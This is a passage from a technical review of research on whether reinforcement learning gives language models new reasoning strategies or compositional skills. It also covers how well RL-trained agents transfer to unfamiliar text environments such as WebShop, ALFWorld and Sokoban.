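Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim a clearer gain. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems at the limit of its ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to a few of these problems, and the model under study learned from those solutions before RL on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated this process three times, using 60 to 103 solutions from the stronger model for each model studied.

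Pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 500-problem mathematics test, rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts. The 538 is a total across five models, so it counts some problems more than once.

This shows that a training process that includes RL can go beyond the base model's observed limit. It doesn't show that RL alone can, because the teacher's solutions may have contained the missing methods, and the study doesn't compare the full process with training on those solutions alone. Still, if the solutions made the difference, getting RL started this way would take little data, since there were so few of them.

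Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly. Two of the base models, one of which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 10% and 12% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, less than one would expect from random guessing. These scores suggest that many attempts ended without an answer or repeated the same wrong ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that relaxing the rule about where in the response the answer had to appear raised base models' scores on every test set.

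Individual results also differed widely from the average change of −0.5 points. Plain RL raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B, slightly more than the teacher-assisted method did. But it lowered pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% for a Llama model on the 500-problem test.

### What pass@k can say about strategies

Pass@k measures how often correct answers appear, but it doesn't directly show which strategy produced them. A model might switch from building an equation before RL to working backwards afterwards, with no change in its pass@k. It might also solve many more problems without learning any new strategy. Suppose a solution takes 100 routine steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time. It then has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time on the first attempt. By the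 usual standard, RL has extended what the model can solve, although it has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already perform.

The five unusual choices show the opposite difficulty. RL made a solution that the base model could already produce more likely, which Yue and colleagues would count as more efficient sampling. But the model went from producing the full solution in one attempt in 100,000 to one in 32, and someone who compared it before and after training would reasonably say that it had learned a new strategy. "RL only amplifies what is already there" and "RL teaches new strategies" can both be true of the same training run, because the first concerns formal support and the second practical support.

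No practical number of attempts can establish exactly which problems the base model is unable to solve. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. If the rate were 0.2%, the base model would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts it would solve the problem at least once about 87% of the time. Whether a problem appears newly solvable after reinforcement learning can therefore depend on the choice of $k$, as well as on settings such as the temperature, which also affect pass@k.

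Pass@k is useful for detecting lost solutions, especially when researchers report it for each problem and check the reasoning. It also matters when a program can check the answers, because an agent can then keep trying until one passes. An agent that gets only one attempt may gain more from a higher pass@1 than it loses from a lower pass@256. To find out whether RL taught the model a new strategy, though, experimenters need tasks where they know which strategies the model had before RL and can recognise the one it uses afterwards.

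## Experiments: whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or new combinations

Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose which strategies their model would know before RL. They first trained it on 2,048 problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with worked solutions. The model had to find either the result of several steps from a starting number (evaluation) or the starting number from the result (inversion). One version of the model was trained only on forward reasoning, another only on backward reasoning, and a third on an even mixture.

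### Choosing between known methods

Take an evaluation problem: start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. Forward reasoning carries out the steps. 7 plus 3 is 10, 10 plus 10 is 20, which wraps round to 9, and 9 times 4 is 36, which wraps round to 3. Backward reasoning calls the unknown result $x$ and undoes the steps, starting with the last. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 times 4 is 12, which wraps round to 1. This gives

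$$3x - 10 - 3 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}, \qquad \text{so} \quad 3x \equiv 9 \quad \text{and} \quad x \equiv 3.$$

Both methods are correct, but backward reasoning has to carry an unknown through every step. For inversion problems, forward reasoning has this disadvantage.

The worked solutions had two to five steps. RL then used 1,024 problems with six to nine steps and rewarded only a correct final answer. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after RL.

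| Worked solutions | Inversion | Evaluation | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that had seen both methods at first chose between them more or less at random. Within about 40 updates, it learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. They distinguish it from strategy improvement, in which a model carries out a known method more reliably, as the backward-only model did on inversion problems.

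They consider selection the main cause of the mixed model's gain, and the table allows a rough check. With the single-method models' original skill, choosing the right method every time would give about 68% accuracy. With their improved skill but a random choice of method, accuracy would be about 55%. Improved skill and the right choice every time would together give about 98%, close to the 95.7% observed. Selection alone would have helped more than improvement alone, but much of the gain required both.

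Improvement also required training on harder problems. After RL on problems with two to five steps, the mixed model scored 60% on longer problems, roughly the score expected if it chose the right method but carried it out no better than before. The same training made the single-method models slightly worse.

No model developed a method that was missing from its worked solutions. The forward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems would have risen if the model had learned to work backwards, but it stayed at 11%, close to the 9% expected from guessing randomly among 11 numbers. RL often had a success to reinforce, because guessing produces at least one correct answer in about half of all groups of eight attempts. But most of those successes were probably lucky, and rewarding lucky answers doesn't teach a better method.

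Having both methods wasn't always enough either. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model ended at 51–54% in three of four settings, about the same as a model with only one method.

RL can also appear to create a reasoning habit when it has only selected one the model already had. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the mixed model's solutions used forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why DeepSeek-R1 went back to correct itself more often after RL.

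### Chains of problems

The same researchers also tested whether RL could teach the model to combine problems. In a chained problem, the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. For example, the first part might be 5x = 5, so x = 1. The second part might then be y + x = 1, so y = 0.

Before RL, one version of the model was trained on the ordinary problems and on worked examples of two-part chains. RL on chains of three to five parts then substantially improved its accuracy. The same RL did not improve the accuracy of a version trained only on the ordinary problems, although that version had learned to solve the separate parts.

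This conflicts with a result by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their tasks apply functions to strings, with each function's output becoming the next one's input. For example, doubling the first letter of "abc" gives "aabc", and reversing that gives "cbaa". Yuan and colleagues report that RL on such nested functions teaches a model to compose functions it already knows separately, and they count composing as a new skill.

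Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, built chains from ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$. The values are 2 and 5, so the sum, $X$, is 7. The second problem originally contained the number 1, which the chained version replaces with $Y$, defined as 6 less than $X$, so the model has to solve the first problem to find out what the second one is.

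They trained four models by RL, either on the original problems or on chains of two, and then tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | RL on single problems | RL on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on chains of two clearly helped with chains of three, but the models may not have become better at chaining itself. A chain of three needs three correct answers. If each answer were correct independently with the same probability, raising accuracy per problem from 74% to 89% would be enough to raise the smallest model's accuracy on whole chains from 40% to 69%.

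Control experiments give better evidence that linking the problems mattered. Xu and colleagues trained the smallest model on several sets of about 12,000 problems and averaged its scores on six ordinary tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It scored 28.1% after RL on single problems and 30.3% after RL on chains. It scored 24.8% when they put the same pairs of problems side by side without linking them, and 28.0% when they linked the problems but supplied the first answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to find and use the intermediate answer.

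The models trained with RL only on single problems still solved 40% to 70% of the three-problem chains, presumably because their earlier training data contained many calculations that use previous results. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether RL strengthens composition, but not of whether RL can create it.

### Parts practised separately

In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues asked whether a model that practises two skills separately learns to combine them. For each pair of skills, they used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on problems that needed one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both.

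The separate skills improved. Accuracy on a problem about rotated polygons rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points, and accuracy on a pattern-matching problem rose from 6% to 22%. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by only a few points, though the best two pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill in those pairs with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. They conclude that RL can promote composition only between skills that fit together closely.

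Some of these combinations may need more than the two skills. One printed test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factor as

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1), \qquad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots. A model that had practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials might find every real root of both polynomials, identify no shared roots and wrongly answer 1. Failure on this problem is therefore weak evidence that the model can't combine the skills it practised.

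The separate parts are easier to define in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). A single-operation task might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to keep track of the list throughout and gets a reward only if the final list is right.

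Training on composed tasks improved accuracy on both composed tasks and single operations. Training on single operations helped much less with composed tasks:

- When the composed task repeated the same operation, there was a small gain.
- When it mixed insertions and deletions, there was little or no gain. Two models from other families showed the same pattern.
- When the model had to work out several partial results and merge them later, accuracy fell quickly to almost zero as the problems got longer, although the same model did nearly perfectly on single operations. Training on composed tasks worked much better here, but accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

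Part of this difference arises because small errors add up over a sequence. Transfer from whole sequences to single operations avoids this problem. If a wrong first operation always spoils the result, a model that fails 2% of whole tasks can get the first operation wrong at most 2% of the time. He et al. add that sequences also produce situations that are rare or absent in single-operation practice. For example, no single-operation task contains several unfinished branches at once.

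The amount of practice may also have contributed. Both kinds of training had the same number of updates, but each composed task contained several operations, so the model trained on composed tasks carried out more operations in total.

He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small study of tool use. Training on requests that needed one function call didn't prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. But these calls can run in parallel, so the study is a weaker test of whether the model can pass a result from one step to the next.

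### New arrangements and new methods

Chains get longer as they combine more parts, so a test on chains may not separate composition from length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, make this criticism of earlier work, including Yuan and colleagues'. They separate the two with Countdown puzzles, in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the solution's shape, $A \times B \times C + D$.

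One study used RL to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers, without any worked solutions. To test composition, the study withheld from training the solution shape $A \div B + C$ and every four-number shape built from it. The smallest model still learned to produce solutions with these shapes, first the three-number shape and then the four-number ones.

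Before RL, the models could already write expressions of the withheld shapes, but they very rarely did so on puzzles where those shapes gave the answer. RL therefore taught them when to use these shapes, much as it taught the mixed arithmetic model when to reason backward. This counts as compositional generalisation because training had withheld the whole family of shapes, but it doesn't show that RL created a new operation or way of reasoning.

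The models also solved longer puzzles than any in training. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 68–75% of those with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

Some shapes were much harder than others with the same number of operations. The table shows how often the smallest model's four-number answers were correct when the main operation was division.

| Shape of the answer | Example | Correct |
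|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | $(A+B) \div (C-D)$ | 88% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | $(A \times B - C) \div D$ | 77% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | $A \div (B - C \div D)$ | 61% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low figure in the last row to the need to look ahead. To reach 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, a player can write $6 \div (1 - 3 \div 4)$. Someone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 6 before working out what to divide it by. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model that writes out its reasoning can work out the bracket before it gives its answer. The difficulty was also smaller in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, where the last two figures were 83% and 80%. For subtraction, the corresponding order was slightly reversed.

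A task may instead need a different method. In one of OMEGA's training problems, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. In the test problem, it must count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three different letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. Listing cases soon becomes unmanageable as $n$ grows. A quicker method is to start with the $3^n$ words that would be possible with unlimited copies, then subtract the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, since only those need more copies than are available. The answer is $3^n - 3$.

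After RL on the familiar problems, accuracy on problems like this remained near zero in most of OMEGA's settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but Sun and colleagues examined the solutions and found that the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler variants. In another setting, finding the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell by 30 points from 70%. Training on one method can therefore make a model worse at problems that need another.

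These results leave open whether RL can find a new method when the reward requires one. The familiar method worked on the training problems, so the reward didn't favor finding another, and the model received no rewards on problems where that method failed. The arithmetic experiment was a stricter test because RL rewarded correct answers to inversion problems, but the forward-only model still didn't learn to work backward.

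### Methods that disappear when conditions change

RL can also teach a model a good method that it then fails to use under slightly different conditions. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, study this by reversing the string task. The model sees a function's code and an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output. Several inputs can give the same output.

Suppose a function replaces each digit of a four-digit string with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3042. The first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 0 or 5, the third 4 or 9, and the fourth 2 or 7. Pang and Wang use the term derivation for working out the options for each digit this way, which lets a model immediately write down valid inputs such as 3042 and 8597. They use the term enumeration for trying whole strings instead, and only 16 of the 10,000 possible strings are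 correct.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 18 functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and the model had to find two inputs for each. On six functions withheld from training, it scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. They then changed the conditions in four ways:

1. Asking for three to six solutions left accuracy above 80%.
2. Outputs of six to ten digits reduced the share of derivation to below half.
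3. Longer outputs combined with more solutions also reduced it to below half.
4. Functions that change the length of the string did the same, and accuracy fell to 6%.

In most failures, the model kept trying strings until it reached its response length limit. The language model that classified the responses counted everything except pure enumeration as derivation, so sound derivation may have been less common than these shares suggest.

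A model might start guessing because derivation has already failed, so the drop in derivation didn't necessarily cause the drop in accuracy. Pang and Wang found that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to predict the method better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that the model had often selected a method before analysing the function.

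To remedy this, they made half of the training problems use one-to-one functions, such as adding 3 to every digit and wrapping round after 9. Each output of such a function has only one solution, so these problems are less like the tests, which ask for several. Even so, the share of derivation nearly doubled and accuracy rose considerably under the changed conditions, while accuracy under the original conditions hardly changed.

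Pang and Wang's explanation is that reward separates the two methods more clearly when only one answer is right. A guess then rarely succeeds, whereas each digit the model derives rules out most of the remaining candidates. Two other changes that make guessing less useful, a shorter limit on responses and extra restrictions on the digits, also increased the share of derivation. The explanation also fits the arithmetic experiment, where one guess in 11 earned a reward.

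The model used derivation, the better method, most often when three quarters of its training problems had a single solution, but it was less accurate than when trained on an even mixture. It made more mistakes in carrying out derivation and had less practice at finding several solutions.

### Why the studies disagree about combination

The studies of combination differ in what RL rewarded and in what counted as new.

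| Study | What RL rewarded | New in the test | Better at combining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Nested functions | Deeper nesting | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of three to five parts | Other chains of that length | Only after worked examples of two-part chains |
| Xu and colleagues | Chains of two problems | Chains of three | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Countdown puzzles | Withheld shapes | Yes |
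| He and colleagues | Single operations | Sequences | Little or not at all |
| He and colleagues | Sequences | Longer sequences | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Two separate skills | Problems needing both | Usually little |

Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate practising parts from practising combinations. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues rewarded only the parts and found weak transfer, as did He and colleagues when they did the same. When the reward depended on combining parts, models usually got better at combining them, and could often combine more parts than they had in training. OMEGA doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues, because it tests a different kind of practice. Models trained from scratch by prediction alone also generalised better when their training data contained more varied combinations.

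The conflict between Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues remains, because both studies rewarded combinations of parts that the model already knew. Both rewards depend on the final answer, so the type of reward can't explain the conflict, but the chance of earning the reward by luck might. The arithmetic task has only 11 possible answers, whereas a random string will almost never be the right output of a nested function. Nearly every success in the string task therefore comes from a response that composed the functions.

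The starting difficulty may also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of three to five parts. A model that rarely completes a two-part chain will complete a five-part chain even less often, so by the sampling argument RL will have few successes to reinforce. The worked examples of two-part chains may have helped mainly by making the first successes common enough for RL to reinforce.

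Earlier training is another possible cause. Before RL, the arithmetic model was trained 20 times on its 2,048 worked solutions, which may have made it less likely to use a different format. The Countdown models had no such training, and Xu and colleagues' models started from general pretraining, so they may have been more likely to produce new arrangements.

The arithmetic model's small size, 1.5 billion parameters, is a poor explanation on its own, because a Countdown model of the same size and family learned to use the withheld shapes. Size may still matter for chains, which require a model to carry intermediate answers forward.

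None of these experiments varied the possible causes one at a time. Researchers could test whether the starting difficulty matters by giving the arithmetic model RL on two-part chains before longer ones, without any worked examples of chains. Using a prime much larger than 11 would show whether lucky guesses were the problem. If the model still failed to learn chaining after both changes, its narrow earlier training would become a more likely explanation.

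## Experiments: agents tested in environments they were not trained in

The arithmetic, string and Countdown experiments tested models on the same kind of problem they had practised. Agents in everyday use also have to handle websites, programs and tools they have never used. To see how well RL prepares them for this, researchers train a language model in one interactive environment, then measure its success in others without further training.

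An agent can fail in a new environment in two ways. In an interface failure, it misreads the description of its situation or gives commands in a form the environment doesn't accept, even if its plan is sound. In a strategy failure, it understands the situation and the commands but chooses badly. Swapping "pick up" and "drop" in the toy grid world tests for interface failures, and the level with eight red doors tests for strategy failures. Either failure lowers the agent's score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

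### Practice in one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters separately in each of five text environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft, and in ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as putting a mug on a desk. BabyAI is the grid world of keys, doors and balls.

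Training on easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.9 it reached after training on easy and hard tasks together. In ALFWorld, training only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 21.4 to 89.7. But easy and hard tasks share an interface, so much of the gain may come from learning how the shop or the house works.

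The gains in other environments were much smaller. The table shows the 7B model's scores.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
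| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training in one environment raised the 7B model's score in the others by 3.4 points. The 3B model's results were similar. After training in WebShop, for example, it gained 73 points there and an average of 6 in the other environments.

The best transfer in the table, from SearchQA to WebShop, seems to involve strategy. Xi and colleagues describe a case in which the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got many irrelevant products, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details.

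Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in the background knowledge that environments require, how they describe situations, and which actions they allow. TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, and models of both sizes improved in them regardless of which other environment they had trained in. ALFWorld and SearchQA have strict rules for commands, and ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent can't tell from the response what it did wrong.

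Xi and colleagues attribute the 7B model's drop from 29 to 10 in WebShop to a habit it learned in BabyAI, which tells the agent which actions are available at each step. They think the agent came to depend on this information and then struggled to produce valid actions without it. That would be an interface failure, but it doesn't explain why the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5, while the 7B model improved slightly in ALFWorld. They didn't test the explanation by removing the list of actions, and the five environments differ in too many ways to separate the causes using the scores.

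### Practice in several environments

Training the 7B model in a second environment usually did little harm to its performance in the first. It scored 86.5 in WebShop after training there, and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them.

Training in all five environments makes an agent competent in them, but doesn't show that it would do better in a sixth. Scores after training in two environments, one after the other, are more informative because three environments remain unused. Averaged over all 20 ordered pairs, the gain in the unused environments was about 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 after training in one. The order sometimes mattered a lot. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.6 in TextCraft, while the reverse order gave 25.0, below the original model's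 score.

Training in two environments gives agents very little variety. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on causal strategies, agents generalised poorly even after training on 195 different patterns of influence. The results from two environments therefore don't rule out much better transfer from training in hundreds.

### What protects performance elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that RL in one environment usually made an agent worse in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B with WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets). The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so for the main comparison they first trained it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

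| RL in | Change in success there | Average change in the other three | Characters per description | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Xi and colleagues may have found small gains rather than losses because their models hadn't trained in any of the test environments and so had less to forget. But this can't be the whole reason, because RL in WebShop cut success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% even in a version of Liu and colleagues' model with no earlier training in ALFWorld.

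Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment does less harm to performance elsewhere if the environment gives the agent more information to process and requires longer plans. Realism seems to matter less. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld much more than Sokoban does, yet the model scored 13.0% on SciWorld after RL in Sokoban and 10.0% after RL in ALFWorld. The amount learned doesn't fully explain the differences in harm. With twice as much training in Sokoban, the model gained 68 points there, more than it had gained in ALFWorld, but it lost an average of 4.7 points elsewhere, compared with 6.7 after ALFWorld.

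With only four environments, almost any two properties might fit the ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning is also crude because they count every failed attempt as 50 steps, so the measure depends heavily on how often the model fails.

They tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. In 15 comparisons on other environments, success rose in 11, fell in three and stayed the same in one. After RL in WebShop, for instance, success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it. This is better evidence than the ranking. However, they also suggest putting a page from WebShop into an ALFWorld room as extra text, and an agent trained that way would already have seen WebShop's descriptions.

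Two choices in training also mattered:

- Demonstrations before RL protected the environments they covered and exposed the others. RL in Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% without the demonstration stage, and from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Sokoban itself was not in the demonstrations, and there the effect reversed. After RL in WebShop, success in Sokoban barely changed without the demonstration stage but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.
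- Agents that wrote out their reasoning usually did better elsewhere. After RL in ALFWorld, the model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. The agents in the second group had no written reasoning in training or in the test, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning protects what the model knows or simply helps it with an unfamiliar task.

### The same task with new commands

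Moving an agent from a kitchen to a shop changes both the task and the interface. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same and changed one rule. They used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which here means behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained language model.

In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model had to give compass directions in training and commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time. The table shows results under the changed rules. The navigation figures are the share of single steps that were correct.

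| Task | Starting score | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL did better in every case, although its gains in the card game were only about three points. The model whose score fell from 80.8% to 1.3% was probably still answering with compass directions. A loss of navigation skill can't explain so large a fall, because guessing among the few available turns would score higher than 1.3%.

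Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models by SFT to play Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. Success fell almost to zero. They then built a fake environment where the instructions asked for numbers but only the old words worked, and success was close to its level in the original game. The models could still choose the right moves but kept using the old words despite the instructions, so their failure with numbers was an interface failure.

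The instructions had been the same in every training example, so the models could do well in training without using them. Lin and colleagues then chose four random words as the commands for each example and stated their meanings in the prompt. Success with unfamiliar command names rose sharply, and success in the fake environment collapsed, as expected if the models were now following the instructions. More variety in the right part of the training data solved the problem, as it had for noun phrases in COGS.

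Lin and colleagues also tested larger boards and extra boxes, which use the same commands but need more planning. Models trained only on the correct moves did much worse here. Adding written reasoning to the training data improved results considerably, and combining it with varied commands matched or beat RL. But the reasoning came from another model that had been trained with RL on each task, with the wrong answers removed. The result therefore shows that SFT can pass on a method that generalises, but not that SFT would have found the method without RL.

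Later work gives further reason to doubt that the training method alone explains the difference. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, report that SFT generalises as well as RL when both have the same total budget of sampled answers, and better than RL if the SFT data also come from a careful mixture of sources. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. Liu and colleagues' experiments mostly test whether a model keeps old abilities.

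### Learning in an unfamiliar world

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested agents in the same environment, but chose environments unlike the text in pretraining. They used Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They measured unfamiliarity by the perplexity of the text that describes a board. For the 1.5B model, the perplexity of Sokoban boards was about 164, whereas guessing evenly among the seven symbols a square can hold would give a perplexity of 7.

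In these games, RL often raised pass@1 slightly while pass@8 fell, as pass@k at large k often did in the mathematics experiments. One exception was the smallest model in Sokoban, whose pass@8 rose from 25.8% to 35.9%. In ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe situations in ordinary English, both measures rose.

Chen and colleagues tried two changes. They added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to each board. Before RL, they also had the model play the game while describing the current board and predicting the next one, replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true boards from the simulator, and trained it on the corrected text by SFT. The table gives pass@1 and pass@8 for the 1.5B model.

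| | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3%, 47.3% | 17.2%, 49.2% |
| RL | 25.6%, 34.0% | 22.1%, 30.7% |
| RL with coordinates | 52.7%, 53.9% | 27.6%, 34.8% |
| Coordinates, prediction, then RL | 59.8%, 69.5% | 70.9%, 75.0% |

In Sokoban, coordinates alone produced most of the gain in pass@1, so the model's main difficulty seems to have been reading the board. In FrozenLake, most of the gain came from learning to predict what would happen next.

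The predictions had to be trained on accurate information. When the model learned from its own beliefs about the boards, pass@1 in Sokoban was 39.2%, worse than with coordinates alone. Many real environments don't supply a true description of their state, so the method would be harder to use there. What the model learned also didn't transfer to FrozenLake, where it scored 15.9% after the full training in Sokoban, compared with 17.2% for the original model. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences such as this one mean little.

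Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They varied the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. On tasks that required tools, the RL agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, while SFT on matched data reduced what the agent could solve. They conclude that RL's effect depends on the type of task. Familiarity with the environment might be part of the reason, since Chen and colleagues also saw pass@8 rise in the two environments their models could already read well.

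### Learning from one attempt to the next

Ordinary RL rewards each attempt separately, so an agent gets no reward for gathering information in an attempt that fails. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that rewards an agent across up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, which stays in its context for the next attempt. A reward on a later attempt also counts towards actions in earlier attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt it is carried back, so an action on the first attempt gets 0.36 of the reward for a success on the third.

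Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four of ALFWorld's six task types, including heating an object and putting it somewhere. They withheld the other two, cooling an object and moving two objects.

| | Four trained types, average | Cooling | Moving two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 59.5% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary RL | 83.3% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 94.4% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

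LaMer's lead was larger on the withheld tasks (about 19 points on average) than on the trained ones (11 points). But the withheld tasks test new combinations more than new strategies. For example, cooling a mug is much like heating one, with a fridge in place of a microwave. The interface also stayed the same, and the prompt listed every permitted action, which left few ways for the interface to cause failures.

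The paper doesn't state how many attempts these ALFWorld figures allow, which could matter a great deal. In MineSweeper, LaMer solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt, fewer than the 52.0% for the best ordinary RL method. With three attempts it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%. Each attempt starts from the same initial state, so an agent that hits a mine can presumably avoid that square next time. This is a modest kind of learning, but the agent did have to learn to use its failures.

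The reflections were more useful than the record of what had happened. Agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record and 74.4% for those that kept both. This gives some support to Byrnes's critics, who argued that RL could teach a model with frozen weights to write notes that help it later, though making three attempts at a small puzzle is far from learning a subject such as linear algebra.

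### What small models can tell us

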